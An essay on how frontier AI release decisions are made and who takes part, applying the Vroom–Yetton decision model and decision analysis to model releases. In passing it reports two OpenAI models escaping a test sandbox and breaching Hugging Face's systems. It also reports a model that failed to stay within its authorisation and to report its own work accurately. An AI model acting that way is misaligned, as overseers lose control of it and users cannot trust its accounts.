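# Stakeholder participation in frontier AI deployment decisions

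## Who decides on a release, and who has a stake in it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best-known ones in late 2026 come from three American companies, OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A deployment decision is a decision to release such a model or one of its features, limit who may use it, change it, or withdraw it. The company that built the model usually makes this decision itself, but many other people have an interest in the outcome. These stakeholders include users, staff, outside experts, regulators, rights holders, and people who are affected by the model but never use it. A few of them take part in the decision, but most hear about it afterwards, if at all.

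### From internal use to withdrawal

Companies seldom release a model in one step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, engineers train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

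Developers often deploy a model externally in stages, giving it first to a small group of trusted partners and widening access later. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for models that could cause very large harms, restricting access this way can count as a safeguard. The reasoning is that partners whose identity the company has checked are unlikely to misuse the model, and that staff can watch for abuse before more people get access.

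After general release, the company may still add a feature, let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which nobody can recall once they are published), adjust its behaviour, or switch it off. Under its framework, OpenAI treats some of these changes as new deployments that need fresh evidence, but only where the change could plausibly carry the model over a threshold of dangerous capability. Making a chatbot more flattering or withdrawing a model that people rely on would not do so. The framework therefore doesn't cover these changes, although users may care about them more than about any it does cover.

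### Who signs, and on what evidence

OpenAI's published framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study with human experts. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. In *Path to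 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, because Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Next, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work, and the risk that remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose narrower conditions.

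The panel can only make recommendations, though. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision on whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may decide without the panel, which the company says cannot "filibuster". The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board may reverse it. Some of this may change, as the company was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

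The company decides whether to consult outsiders. The panel "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, also says it "may solicit" input from outside experts and other stakeholders. The company publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, when the model launches, so the public sees it only after the release decision.

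OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a fair example of a company deciding alone. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the company held the model back because of concerns its own researchers had raised. In a statement included in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. She described a trade-off in which a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is less lazy but harder to keep within bounds. Neither account describes customers, outside testers or officials taking part in decisions about that trade-off.

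Anthropic's process involves outsiders a little more. Under an earlier version of its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly judged whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from the company's management, has been able to request outside review of those reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

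GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting such a framework, and traces the influence of these frameworks on laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the evidence the frameworks require is mostly about catastrophe. OpenAI's legal framework has a lower threshold than the company's own framework, covering risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Even so, a company could follow every step of either document without asking whether a new feature would humiliate someone.

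### What stakeholders hold

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, define public stakeholders as the people and groups outside an AI firm who depend on its products, have an interest in them, or are affected by them. For a general-purpose model, that could be almost anyone, and the group changes as people find new uses for the model. Sorting stakeholders by what they hold is more practical.

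Some stakeholders know things that the company does not. Biologists and security researchers can tell whether an answer that looks alarming would help an attacker. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it brings in outside assessors to check its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more visible. Users also know what they use the model for, which the developer often does not.

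Others can refuse to accept a release or obstruct it. Regulators can use their legal powers, rights holders can go to court, business customers can buy elsewhere, and employees can resign or talk to the press. People without a formal role can sometimes obstruct a release too. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who had not been consulted about driverless cars and disabled them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

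That leaves the people who face harm but have neither special knowledge nor leverage over the company. They include a person whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image tool, and a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attack that a model made easier. They can be at risk well before a model is released. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Neither model had been deployed to the public. Hugging Face had the standing to complain and be heard, which few private individuals would have.

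These categories overlap, and a group can move from one to another. People with no power over a company, for example, gain some when they organise. The categories still predict which groups a company will listen to without being pressed. A company loses money when it is ill-informed or obstructed, but it may lose nothing, at least for a while, when its product harms people who neither buy it nor can stop it.

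### How much say

At a minimum, a company can tell people what it decided and some of the reasons. System cards do this, as does OpenAI's rule that employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the panel's recommendation.

Consultation goes further, in that the company asks for views and listens to them before it decides. It includes testing by outside experts, polls of users, and more ambitious exercises in which members of the public deliberate together. Anthropic, for instance, had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor point out that in such exercises the firm usually controls the agenda and judges which recommendations are feasible. They draw on Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation by how much power they transfer, and objected that consultation lets the powerful claim to have considered all sides while nothing changes.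 A more recent name for this complaint is "participation washing". Some consultation is narrow for practical reasons, though, because deadlines are tight and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which uses to ask about.

In a joint decision, outsiders share in the choice itself, which is rare at frontier companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes close by approving the reviewers who examine the evidence, but the company still decides on the release. The holder of a veto can stop or reverse a decision without helping to shape it. OpenAI's board has a veto inside the company, and a government may have one from outside. Leadership theorists use a finer division, with five decision processes ranging from deciding alone to deciding jointly.

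Cohen and Suzor propose strengthening contestation, the ability of outsiders to challenge a company's decision after it is made, through courts, ombudsmen or organised pressure. This requires that people can organise, that power within the governing arrangements is divided, and that people can get information from somewhere other than the company. Their argument suits general-purpose models well. If effects emerge over time, no meeting held before release can include everyone the model will affect, but the prospect of a challenge gives the company a reason to consider those who were absent. However, a challenge comes after the harm has begun, and it comes too late altogether for a model whose weights are already public.

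### Whom developers involve in practice

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) provides the fullest recent evidence on who takes part. The researchers first examined 56 guidance documents from 29 public bodies, civil society groups and other non-commercial organisations to find out why these recommend involving stakeholders. They found five reasons: to rebalance power over decisions, to understand the setting in which people will use a system, to anticipate risks, to build public understanding and trust, and to allow public scrutiny. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking each about one system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them at length.

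Of the respondents, 58% said they had involved typical end-users and 23% had involved domain experts. Only 11% had involved people who do not use the system but are affected by it, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public.

Those are shares of the whole sample, including practitioners who did not expect their system to affect non-users. Of the roughly 42 who did expect this, 14% had involved non-users, compared with 9% of everybody else. The difference was not statistically significant, though with groups this small the test could have missed a modest effect. Even among developers who foresaw an effect on non-users, most did not involve them.

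The rest of the survey helps explain why. When Kallina and colleagues asked who sets the scope of stakeholder involvement, 44% named the development team, 35% top executives and 35% the legal team; only 14% named anyone responsible for ethics. Outsiders mainly took part in prototype and usability tests, after the system's purpose had been settled. None of the ten interviewees had seen a system's objectives worked out with its users or the people it would affect. One, who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

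Research projects that set out to be participatory can also leave out people with a stake, though to a lesser degree. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 of them and found that they mostly recruited end-users or the workers who produce and label data. Some left out people with a less direct connection. One team building a tool for healthcare workers, for example, did not include the workers' patients.

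It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier companies, because Kallina and colleagues surveyed AI practitioners in general. They recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants; 84% lived in Europe, including 37% in the UK, and many worked on software for use inside a single organisation. The survey also asked about development as a whole, of which release was only a part. Frontier companies have outside testers and published procedures that many of these respondents' employers probably lack, but they also affect far more non-users, who are harder to identify and so easier to leave out. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it is likely to have attracted people who already cared about it.

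### Deciding alone or consulting

A company that decides alone can act within hours when a model misbehaves. Its engineers know the system better than any outsider, consulting widely about a security weakness would alert the people most eager to exploit it, and when one executive signs off, everyone knows who is responsible. But engineers cannot foresee everything a model will do when it is used in a hospital or by a lonely teenager, the people who bear the risk have not consented to it, and a handful of executives have no obvious mandate to decide for everyone else. OpenAI has conceded this last point in one case. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company's view that whether to go ahead with AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". If that is right for the largest decision, it is probably right for some smaller ones, yet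 no company can put every update to a vote. Developers need a way to tell, before they decide, which releases call for other people's knowledge or consent, whose, and how much say to give them.

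## When a leader should consult: the Vroom–Yetton model and its tests

Organisational psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on the choice managers face between deciding alone and consulting. Some early researchers hoped to find one best way to lead. In 1960, the American social psychologist Rensis Likert recommended participative groups to managers without qualification. Contingency models instead assume that the right way to lead or decide depends on the situation.

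Fred Fiedler's theory of leadership, from the 1960s, is among the best known. Fiedler believed that a leader's style hardly changes. He measured it by asking leaders to describe the person they had worked with least well. Those who described that person kindly counted as relationship-oriented, and the rest as task-oriented. Task-oriented leaders did best when they had either a lot of control over the situation or very little, and relationship-oriented leaders did best in between. An organisation should therefore pick the leader to fit the situation, or change the situation to fit the leader. Paul Hersey and Ken Blanchard, who published the first version of their theory in 1969, thought that leaders could change their style, and that they should direct people less closely as those people became more able and willing to do the job.

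Both theories concern a leader's general manner towards a group, so they give little help to a manager deciding whom to involve in a particular decision. Vroom and Yetton's *Leadership and Decision-Making* (1973) addressed this narrower problem. Victor Vroom, a psychologist, had begun the research at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, where Philip Yetton was a doctoral student. Managers described two of their own decisions to the researchers, one a success and one a clear failure, and reported how far they had involved their teams in each. According to Decision Making for Leaders' *The Historical Background of Expert System*, an account on Vroom's own website, the collection grew to more than a thousand decisions from companies, governments, armed forces and community organisations. The researchers found no simple relationship between a leader's style and success, so they tried to work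 out which style suits which situation.

### Five processes and seven questions

Vroom and Yetton described five processes a leader can use to make a decision, ordered by how much influence each gives the group. They wrote about managers and subordinates. In a release decision, the leader is the executive or committee with the final say, and the group is the stakeholders the company might involve.

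- Decide alone: the leader makes the decision with the information already to hand.
- Gather facts and decide: the leader gets specific information from members of the group and then decides. Members may never learn what the problem is, and the leader does not ask them for solutions.
- Consult individually: the leader explains the problem to members one at a time, hears their ideas, and then decides.
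- Consult as a group: the leader explains the problem to members together, hears their ideas in a meeting, and then decides.
- Decide jointly: the leader puts the problem to the group, chairs the discussion, and accepts whatever solution the whole group supports.

The leader gives up the final choice only in a joint decision. In a consultation, the leader may hear everyone's advice and still decide against it. By these definitions, a developer that hires a laboratory to measure whether a model would help attackers is gathering facts, even if the laboratory's staff are leading experts. It consults them only if it also explains the release it is considering and asks what they would do.

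To choose among the processes, the leader answers seven questions with yes or no.

1. Quality: are some of the options better than others on technical or rational grounds?
2. Information: does the leader know enough to make a good decision alone?
3. Structure: does the leader know what information is missing, who has it, and what the options are?
4. Need for acceptance: does carrying out the decision depend on the group's accepting it?
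5. Assured acceptance: if the leader decided alone, would the group be reasonably certain to accept the decision?
6. Shared goals: do members of the group share the organisation's goals in solving this problem?
7. Conflict: are members likely to disagree with one another about the best solution?

Vroom and Yetton took the distinction between quality and acceptance from the psychologist Norman Maier, who had pointed out that decisions differ in how much they need of each. For example, a company's tax return has to be correct whether or not staff like it, while a holiday rota can take many equally sensible forms but needs the staff's acceptance.

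### The rules that strike out processes

The answers determine which of seven rules apply. Each rule eliminates the processes that would endanger the decision's quality or acceptance in a certain kind of situation, and the processes that remain form the feasible set.

| Rule | When it applies | What it strikes out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Quality matters and the leader lacks information | Decide alone |
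| Shared goals | Quality matters and the group does not share the organisation's goals | Decide jointly |
| Unstructured problem | Quality matters, the leader lacks information, and the problem is unstructured | Decide alone; gather facts and decide; consult individually |
| Acceptance | Acceptance is critical and not assured | Decide alone; gather facts and decide |
| Conflict | Acceptance is critical and not assured, and members are likely to disagree | Decide alone; gather facts and decide; consult individually |
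| Fairness | Quality does not matter, and acceptance is critical and not assured | Everything except decide jointly |
| Priority of acceptance | Acceptance is critical and not assured, and the group shares the organisation's goals | Everything except decide jointly |

The information rule makes sense because a leader who lacks the facts and asks nobody is guessing. The rule for unstructured problems goes further because a leader who cannot say which facts are missing does not know what to ask or whom. Each person may know only part of what is needed, and the parts come together only when people hear one another. The shared-goals rule keeps the leader from handing the choice to people who want something else, since they may pick what suits them at the organisation's expense. The leader can still consult them, because the leader remains free to reject their advice.

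The acceptance rule reflects the common observation that people resist decisions they had no part in, and supplying a fact on request does not count as taking part. If members also disagree among themselves, the conflict rule requires a meeting, because talking to each of them privately leaves the disagreement unresolved, and those who lose never hear the other side's reasons. The fairness rule covers cases like the holiday rota, where the options are equally good and all that matters is that people accept the result. The rule that gives priority to acceptance depends on the leader being able to trust that the group wants what the organisation wants. A joint decision then wins the most acceptance without putting quality at risk.

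The rules never eliminate all five processes. Only the shared-goals rule eliminates a joint decision, and it applies only when quality matters and goals differ. Only two rules eliminate group consultation. The fairness rule applies only when quality does not matter, and the rule that gives priority to acceptance applies only when goals are shared. Neither can apply at the same time as the shared-goals rule, so at least one of these two processes always remains. The rules therefore eliminate group consultation only when they require the leader to give up the final say.

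### Choosing within the feasible set

Often several processes pass the tests, and Vroom and Yetton offered two ways to choose among them. Their Model A picks the feasible process that takes the least time, which is always the one that involves the group least. Model B picks the one that involves the group most, on the view that people learn about their organisation's problems, and how to work together, by helping to solve them. Vroom later renamed the models time-driven and development-driven. Managers liked having a procedure, and in the 1970s Peter Fuss, a director at Bell Labs, built a hand-held box with eight switches to describe the situation and five lights to show the feasible processes.

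Under the 1973 rules, a leader first rules out any process that doesn't protect the quality and acceptance of the decision. Even a leader in a hurry may save time only by choosing among the processes that remain.

Managers followed the rules fairly often without knowing them. In *A New Look at Managerial Decision Making* (1973), Vroom reported that the typical manager used a process from the feasible set in about two-thirds of situations, and exactly the one Model A prescribes in about 40%. When managers broke a rule, it was more often one that protects subordinates' acceptance of a decision than one that protects its quality.

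### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to replace the default model in its chat service with a newer one and switch off the old one, much as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o. The group here is the people who use the service.

Quality matters, because the two models differ in accuracy, cost and safety. The company has test scores and usage figures, but it lacks information about what people rely on the old model for. The problem is unstructured, because staff could not list the missing facts and then collect them. Acceptance is critical if subscribers can cancel and businesses have built products on the old model. It is not assured, because many users will notice the change and some will dislike it. Users do not share the company's goals, which include no longer paying to run two models. They are also likely to disagree with one another. A programmer may want speed, while someone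 who talks to the model every evening may want it to stay as it is.

The rules leave only "consult as a group". The information rule excludes deciding alone, the shared-goals rule excludes deciding jointly, and the rule for unstructured problems excludes gathering facts and consulting individually. The acceptance and conflict rules exclude only processes that other rules have already excluded. The fairness rule does not apply because quality matters, and the rule that gives priority to acceptance does not apply because the goals differ.

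A few changes to the answers show how firm that result is.

| Change to the answers | Feasible set | Quickest feasible process |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consult as a group | Consult as a group |
| The company has enough information | Consult as a group | Consult as a group |
| Acceptance is not critical | Consult as a group | Consult as a group |
| The company has enough information and acceptance is not critical | Everything except decide jointly | Decide alone |
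| Users share the company's goals | Decide jointly | Decide jointly |

The company needs a group meeting both because it does not know what information it lacks and because users who disagree have to accept the result. Either reason is enough on its own, so the company may decide alone only if neither applies. That might be the case if the new version closed a security hole and otherwise behaved just like the old one. Even then, a company that followed Model B would hold the meeting, because it would still be feasible.

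Changing only the answer to the shared-goals question changes the model's prescription from a meeting that advises the company to one that makes the decision. That answer depends largely on how the company describes its goal. Users clearly do not share the goal of cutting running costs, but they may share the goal of giving people a service that works well for them.

The prescribed process is also more demanding than it sounds. A company might invite a few dozen users with very different habits, explain why it wants to retire the old model and what keeping it would cost, let them argue about it, and then decide. A poll, even of a million users, would not meet the definition because respondents answer alone and never hear why others disagree. It is closer to gathering facts.

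### From rules to equations

Vroom himself came to stress a weakness in the rules, which Decision Making for Leaders compares to commandments. A process either broke a rule or did not, and all processes that broke none counted as equally good. In a typical set of situations, all five processes remained in the feasible set almost half the time. The rules then gave the leader no help on quality or acceptance, leaving only the preference for speed or development to decide the choice. The yes/no answers were also crude, since a company seldom knows everything or nothing about how people use its product.

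In *The New Leadership* (1988), Vroom and Arthur Jago, a former student of Vroom's, replaced the rules with equations. They let leaders answer most questions on a five-point scale, and they raised the number of questions from seven to twelve. The new ones cover whether members of the group have enough information themselves, whether severe time pressure limits the leader's ability to involve them, whether bringing scattered people together would cost too much, and how much the leader cares about saving time and about developing the group. Vroom and Jago then estimated how effective the decision would be under each process:

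DEff = DQual + DComm − DTP

Here DEff is the effectiveness of the decision, DQual is its quality, DComm is the group's commitment to it (the new name for acceptance), and DTP is a penalty for the harm that delay would do. A second equation adds the wider effects on the organisation:

OEff = DEff − Cost + Development

OEff is overall effectiveness, Cost is the value of the time people spend taking part, and Development is the value of what they learn from it. Further formulas calculate the terms from the leader's answers to the twelve questions.

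Because the terms add up, a process that puts quality at slight risk can now score highest if it gains a great deal of commitment, which the 1973 rules never allowed. The leader can also weigh time pressure against both. If a chat model has begun to give people dangerous advice, every day of discussion adds to DTP, and deciding alone may score highest even though the company lacks information and users will object. The question about the group's information separates consulting to improve the decision from consulting to win commitment, which the older rules did not clearly distinguish. Ordinary users know a lot about what they do with a chatbot and very little about whether it could help someone attack a power grid. On the attack question, a meeting with them might win their commitment, but it would not improve the decision.

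The 1988 version is so complex that it really needs a computer program. Richard Field, who tested the model repeatedly, had complained in 1979 that even the first version was too complex for practical use.

Vroom simplified the model again in 2000. He treated gathering facts as part of deciding alone and added delegating, in which the group decides within limits the leader sets. The leader rates seven factors as high or low: the significance of the decision, the importance of commitment, the leader's expertise, the likelihood of commitment, the group's support for the organisation's objectives, the group's expertise, and its competence at working together. A printed chart then leads to a single recommendation. For the chat-model example, the chart built for speed also leads to consulting the group. Software versions kept more detail, such as the model in *Educating managers for decision making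 and leadership* (Vroom, 2003), which has five levels of participation and 11 situational factors. With the 1973 rules, though, anyone can check by hand which answer ruled out which process, and most of the published tests concern those rules.

### Do decisions that follow the rules turn out better?

Vroom and Jago ran an early test of the model themselves in 1978. They asked 96 managers who did not know the model to describe one successful and one unsuccessful decision, then used their answers to determine whether each decision was made by a process in the model's feasible set. Of the 181 usable decisions, 68% of those made by a feasible process were successful, compared with 22% of the others.

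These figures don't predict how often a manager will succeed, because the researchers had asked for equal numbers of successes and failures. Only the gap between the two groups is informative, and it is very large. But the same person described the situation, the process and the outcome from memory, knowing how things had turned out.

Field's 1982 laboratory experiment avoided this problem. Field put 276 business students into four-person groups and assigned the process each group was to use, so the results did not depend on recollections that hindsight could distort. Decisions made by a feasible process were effective in 49% of cases, against 36% for the rest. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in the managers' recollections, where the odds of success were more than seven times as high inside the feasible set as outside it. In the experiment they were less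 than twice as high. Some of the reduction may come from the artificial setting, since students in a laboratory have little reason to sabotage a decision they dislike, and some surely comes from removing hindsight.

Vroom and Jago later pooled six studies by different investigators and found that 62% of decisions that followed the model succeeded, compared with 37% of those that did not. *Decision Making for Leaders* describes this as making success about twice as likely, though the ratio is closer to 1.7.

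*Leadership decision making* (1978), a thesis at Cranfield, a British university, compared leaders whose businesses were broadly alike in technology, tasks, levels of hierarchy and surroundings. Leaders who closely followed the Vroom–Yetton model had more productive operations, and their workers were more satisfied with their supervision. A general preference for participation was not linked to higher productivity, and it was linked to lower satisfaction. A contingency theory predicts this pattern, which counts against Likert's unqualified advice. The thesis acknowledges that it does not explain why leaders who had never been trained in the model followed it. They may simply have been good managers, in which case the model describes their judgment but did not improve it.

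Early tests supported the model's other rules, but several failed to support the conflict rule, which says that meetings work better than private conversations when people disagree. Ettling and Jago (1988), in *Participation Under Conditions of Conflict*, tested this rule by itself in an experiment and found that, under conflict, group meetings won more acceptance than consulting people one by one. Crouch and Yetton (the latter one of the model's inventors) found that the results also depend on the manager. In *Manager behavior, leadership style, and subordinate performance* (1987), they studied 89 managers and 358 of their subordinates and measured how far each manager treated open disagreement as legitimate. Managers who used group methods to resolve conflict had better-performing subordinates if they were above a certain level on this measure, and worse-performing ones if they were below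 it. A meeting of people who disagree can therefore do harm if whoever runs it doesn't accept open disagreement. An AI company that brings users, critics and rights holders into one room also needs someone to run the meeting who treats their disagreement as legitimate.

### What subordinates report

Nearly all the evidence from real organisations that favours the model comes from managers. If a company is to use the model to judge when it has consulted enough, the evidence should also include the views of the people it consulted and those it did not.

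Subordinates' judgments support the Vroom–Yetton model less well than leaders' judgments do. In 1984 Madeline Heilman and colleagues asked people to judge descriptions of leaders who either decided alone or let the group take part, in situations where the model prescribes one or the other. People who imagined themselves as the leader rated a leader more highly for doing what the model prescribes. Those who imagined themselves as a subordinate preferred the participative leader, whatever the situation.

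Schuller (1982), in *Follower Acceptance of Variability of Leadership Style in Decision-Making*, had reached a more favorable result. Schuller suspected that subordinates would dislike a leader who kept changing style, and asked 280 undergraduates to read a series of decisions as if they belonged to the leader's group. Some read about a leader who followed the Vroom–Yetton model, and others about one who was always authoritarian, always consultative or always group-oriented. Students found the leader who varied no less satisfactory than the others, and nearly half preferred that approach. So followers can accept a leader who sometimes decides alone, although the participants here, as in most of the experiments, were students imagining a job.

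In 1990, Field and Robert House tested the model in real workplaces. They asked 44 managers to describe a successful and an unsuccessful decision, much as Vroom and Jago had done, and then asked the managers' subordinates about the same decisions. The managers' reports supported the model, but the subordinates' reports did not.

Knowing how a decision turned out may have biased the managers' answers. A manager who knows that a project went well, and who believes that good managers consult, may remember consulting even if they did not. *The Impact of Leaders' Implicit Theories of Employee Participation* (1999) tested for this bias by giving leaders information about performance and then having them rate their own decision-making. The ratings were biased, so studies that rely on managers' own reports probably overstate the model's validity.

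Some subordinates may misjudge what a situation required because they cannot see the deadline or the facts the leader had. This defence of the model fails where acceptance is at stake, because there the manager was supposed to win the subordinates over. Overall, the evidence modestly favours the rules on quality, but on acceptance it depends on whether one asks managers or subordinates. A company's own statement that it consulted widely on a release is the same kind of evidence as a manager's recollection.

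### From employees to citizens

John Clayton Thomas, an American scholar of public administration, adapted the model to government, where managers decide about landfills, bus routes and dams, and the people affected do not work for them. He set out his version in *Public Involvement in Public Management* (1990) and developed it in the book *Public Participation in Public Decisions* (1995).

The five processes become five degrees of public involvement. A public manager may decide alone, seek information from parts of the public and then decide, consult parts of the public separately, consult the public as one assembled group, or reach agreement with the assembled public. In the third, the manager talks to segments of the public, such as residents, shopkeepers and bus drivers, whereas in the original model a company boss would talk to individuals.

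Thomas also changed the questions. The manager now asks which requirements any decision must meet, such as a budget, a law or a scientific standard, instead of whether quality matters. The manager can then tell the public before the discussion starts what is not negotiable. Thomas also merged the two questions about acceptance and added one about who the relevant public is, and whether it is one organised group, several, an unorganised public or some mixture. The answer affects how to involve people as well as how much. A manager can negotiate with a residents' association, but an unorganised public has nobody to negotiate for it, and the manager may need surveys or open meetings to reach it.

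Thomas tested the adaptation on case histories of 42 public decisions. He compared the involvement in each decision with what the adapted model prescribed, and found that decisions tended to be more effective when the two were close. The test extended beyond the workplace and did not rely on managers rating themselves. But it was small, and case histories have their own hindsight problem, because someone writing about a failed project will naturally look for the moment when the agency shut people out.

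### When the group is the public

A public manager usually has a territory, and the people in it form a rough list of stakeholders. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such territory, and its users include people who use pseudonyms and firms that resell access. Four of the seven Vroom–Yetton questions concern the group itself (two about acceptance, one about shared goals and one about conflict), so a company that chooses the group largely determines those four answers. For example, business customers may welcome a new model that people who use the old one for company would hate.

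The sensible solution is to answer the questions separately for each group. In the worked example, the company might need a specific measurement from security researchers, whose acceptance it doesn't need, and a discussion with long-standing users. Under the rules, it would then gather facts from the researchers and consult the users as a group for the same release. This makes the model more useful, but it doesn't help groups that the company fails to list.

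Members of the public also lack the ties that come with a common employer. Employees attend meetings because it is their job, they can hear confidential plans, and most of them want the firm to survive. When a decision involves an unfixed weakness, the company therefore has to consult a smaller group bound to secrecy, which knows about the weakness but cannot speak for everyone else. Acceptance also means something different for the public. A subordinate who dislikes a decision has to keep working under it, and may do so badly, whereas a user can leave. A company that sees few cancellations may take this for acceptance when people only lack a good alternative.

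The most serious difficulty is with people who are harmed by a decision but have no part in carrying it out. Vroom and Yetton cared about acceptance because managers need subordinates to implement what they decide. A company that releases a tool for editing photographs of real people does not need those people to do anything, so, read literally, the model does not treat their acceptance as critical. The four rules that protect acceptance then do not apply, and if the company also believes that it has enough information, it may decide alone. The company is therefore least restricted when the people affected have the best grounds for complaint. Thomas's version has the same gap because it also ties acceptance to implementation, although a public agency at least has to answer to voters.

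Counting harm to outsiders as part of the decision's quality would close part of the gap. The company must then ask whether it knows how the tool would hurt people and how badly, and often it does not. In that case the information rule requires it to ask someone, and if it does not know what to ask, it must consult a group. But this brings outsiders in only as sources of information. They get no say over whether the harm is worth accepting, and a company that fully understood the harm would have no duty to involve them. Anyone who thinks people should have a voice in risks others impose on them needs a further principle, which the Vroom–Yetton model lacks. The simplest amendment would treat acceptance as critical whenever a decision could seriously harm people, whether or not the company needs their cooperation.

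The leader also diagnoses its own case. In the worked example, a company that wanted to avoid consulting would only have to answer that it knows enough and that users' acceptance does not matter much. Both answers are matters of judgment, and a confident firm racing its competitors is likely to err in its own favour. The company could also abuse the question about shared goals by ruling out a joint decision on the grounds that the public does not share its goals, when those goals may be what the public disputes. Vroom and Yetton were writing for an organisation's managers, so they could take its aims as given, but a regulator or a person in the photograph has no reason to do so.

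As a partial remedy, a company could, with little effort, write down its seven answers for each group before a release and show them to somebody outside the decision. An answer such as "we know how people use this feature" is specific, and users can often show within days that it was wrong, whereas nobody can check a general claim to have consulted appropriately.

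## How to judge the quality and acceptance of a release decision

The Vroom–Yetton rules, and the equations that replaced them, rely on the leader's own answers about quality and acceptance. Checking whether a company chose the right process for a release therefore requires ways to judge quality and acceptance that don't depend on the company's own assessment.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

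In the 1960s Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, coined the term "decision analysis" for a method of choosing under uncertainty. The analyst sets out the options, how likely each result is and how much it matters. In Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, Howard insisted that nobody can judge a decision by what happened afterwards. Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* quotes his definitions of a good decision as one that follows logically from the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome as one that people value highly.

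Suppose a company has run its usual tests on a new model and must either release it now or hold it for a month while staff test it further. The testers estimate a 4% chance that they missed a serious flaw. If the model is sound, a month of use is worth $10 million to the company and its users. If it is flawed, it will do $50 million of harm before the company withdraws it. Holding the model back produces no gain or loss.

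Expected value of releasing = 0.96 × $10m − 0.04 × $50m = $7.6m

Suppose the company releases the model and the flaw causes harm. The decision was still a good one if 4% was a fair estimate of the chance of a flaw, given the evidence. A company that faced the same choice 25 times would expect one such failure and a net gain of $190 million. Releasing is worthwhile until the chance of a flaw passes one in six. If the evidence pointed to 30%, releasing would be a bad decision, even though it would turn out well seven times in ten.

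The quality of a release decision depends on what the company could have found out as well as what it knew. Suppose a further test, costing $500,000 including the delay, would certainly have revealed the flaw if it existed. The company could have expected $9.1 million instead of $7.6 million by running the test and releasing only a sound model, so skipping it was a mistake whether or not the flaw existed. Not knowing about a flaw excuses the company only if finding out would have cost more than the information was worth, which here is $2 million.

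The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. If $45 million of the harm falls on outsiders and the company leaves that out, releasing looks worthwhile as long as the chance of a flaw is below two in three. Howard's definition takes the decision-maker's preferences as given, so such a release could qualify as a good decision unless judging its quality includes harm to outsiders.

People find it hard to ignore outcomes even when they mean to. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had students rate the thinking behind other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking higher when the outcome was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 people,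 up from 20 in the original. Ratings of the same medical decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on how it turned out, a large effect. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64.

Unlike those students, outsiders judging a real release don't know what the company knew, so the outcome gives them some information. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the company's 4% risk estimate is accurate or that the company is overconfident and the true risk is 20%. A failure is five times as likely in the second case, so seeing one should raise the observer's belief in overconfidence from 50% to about 83%. A release without a failure should lower it only to about 45%. A serious incident is therefore a good reason to look into how a company decided, while a quiet launch is very weak evidence in the company's favour.

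### Tests of quality

According to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of American transport officials, a good decision fits the facts, fits the organisation's values, is practical (which includes being acceptable to the people it affects), and can change when new information arrives. These criteria are too general to apply directly to a frontier model, but they suggest more specific checks.

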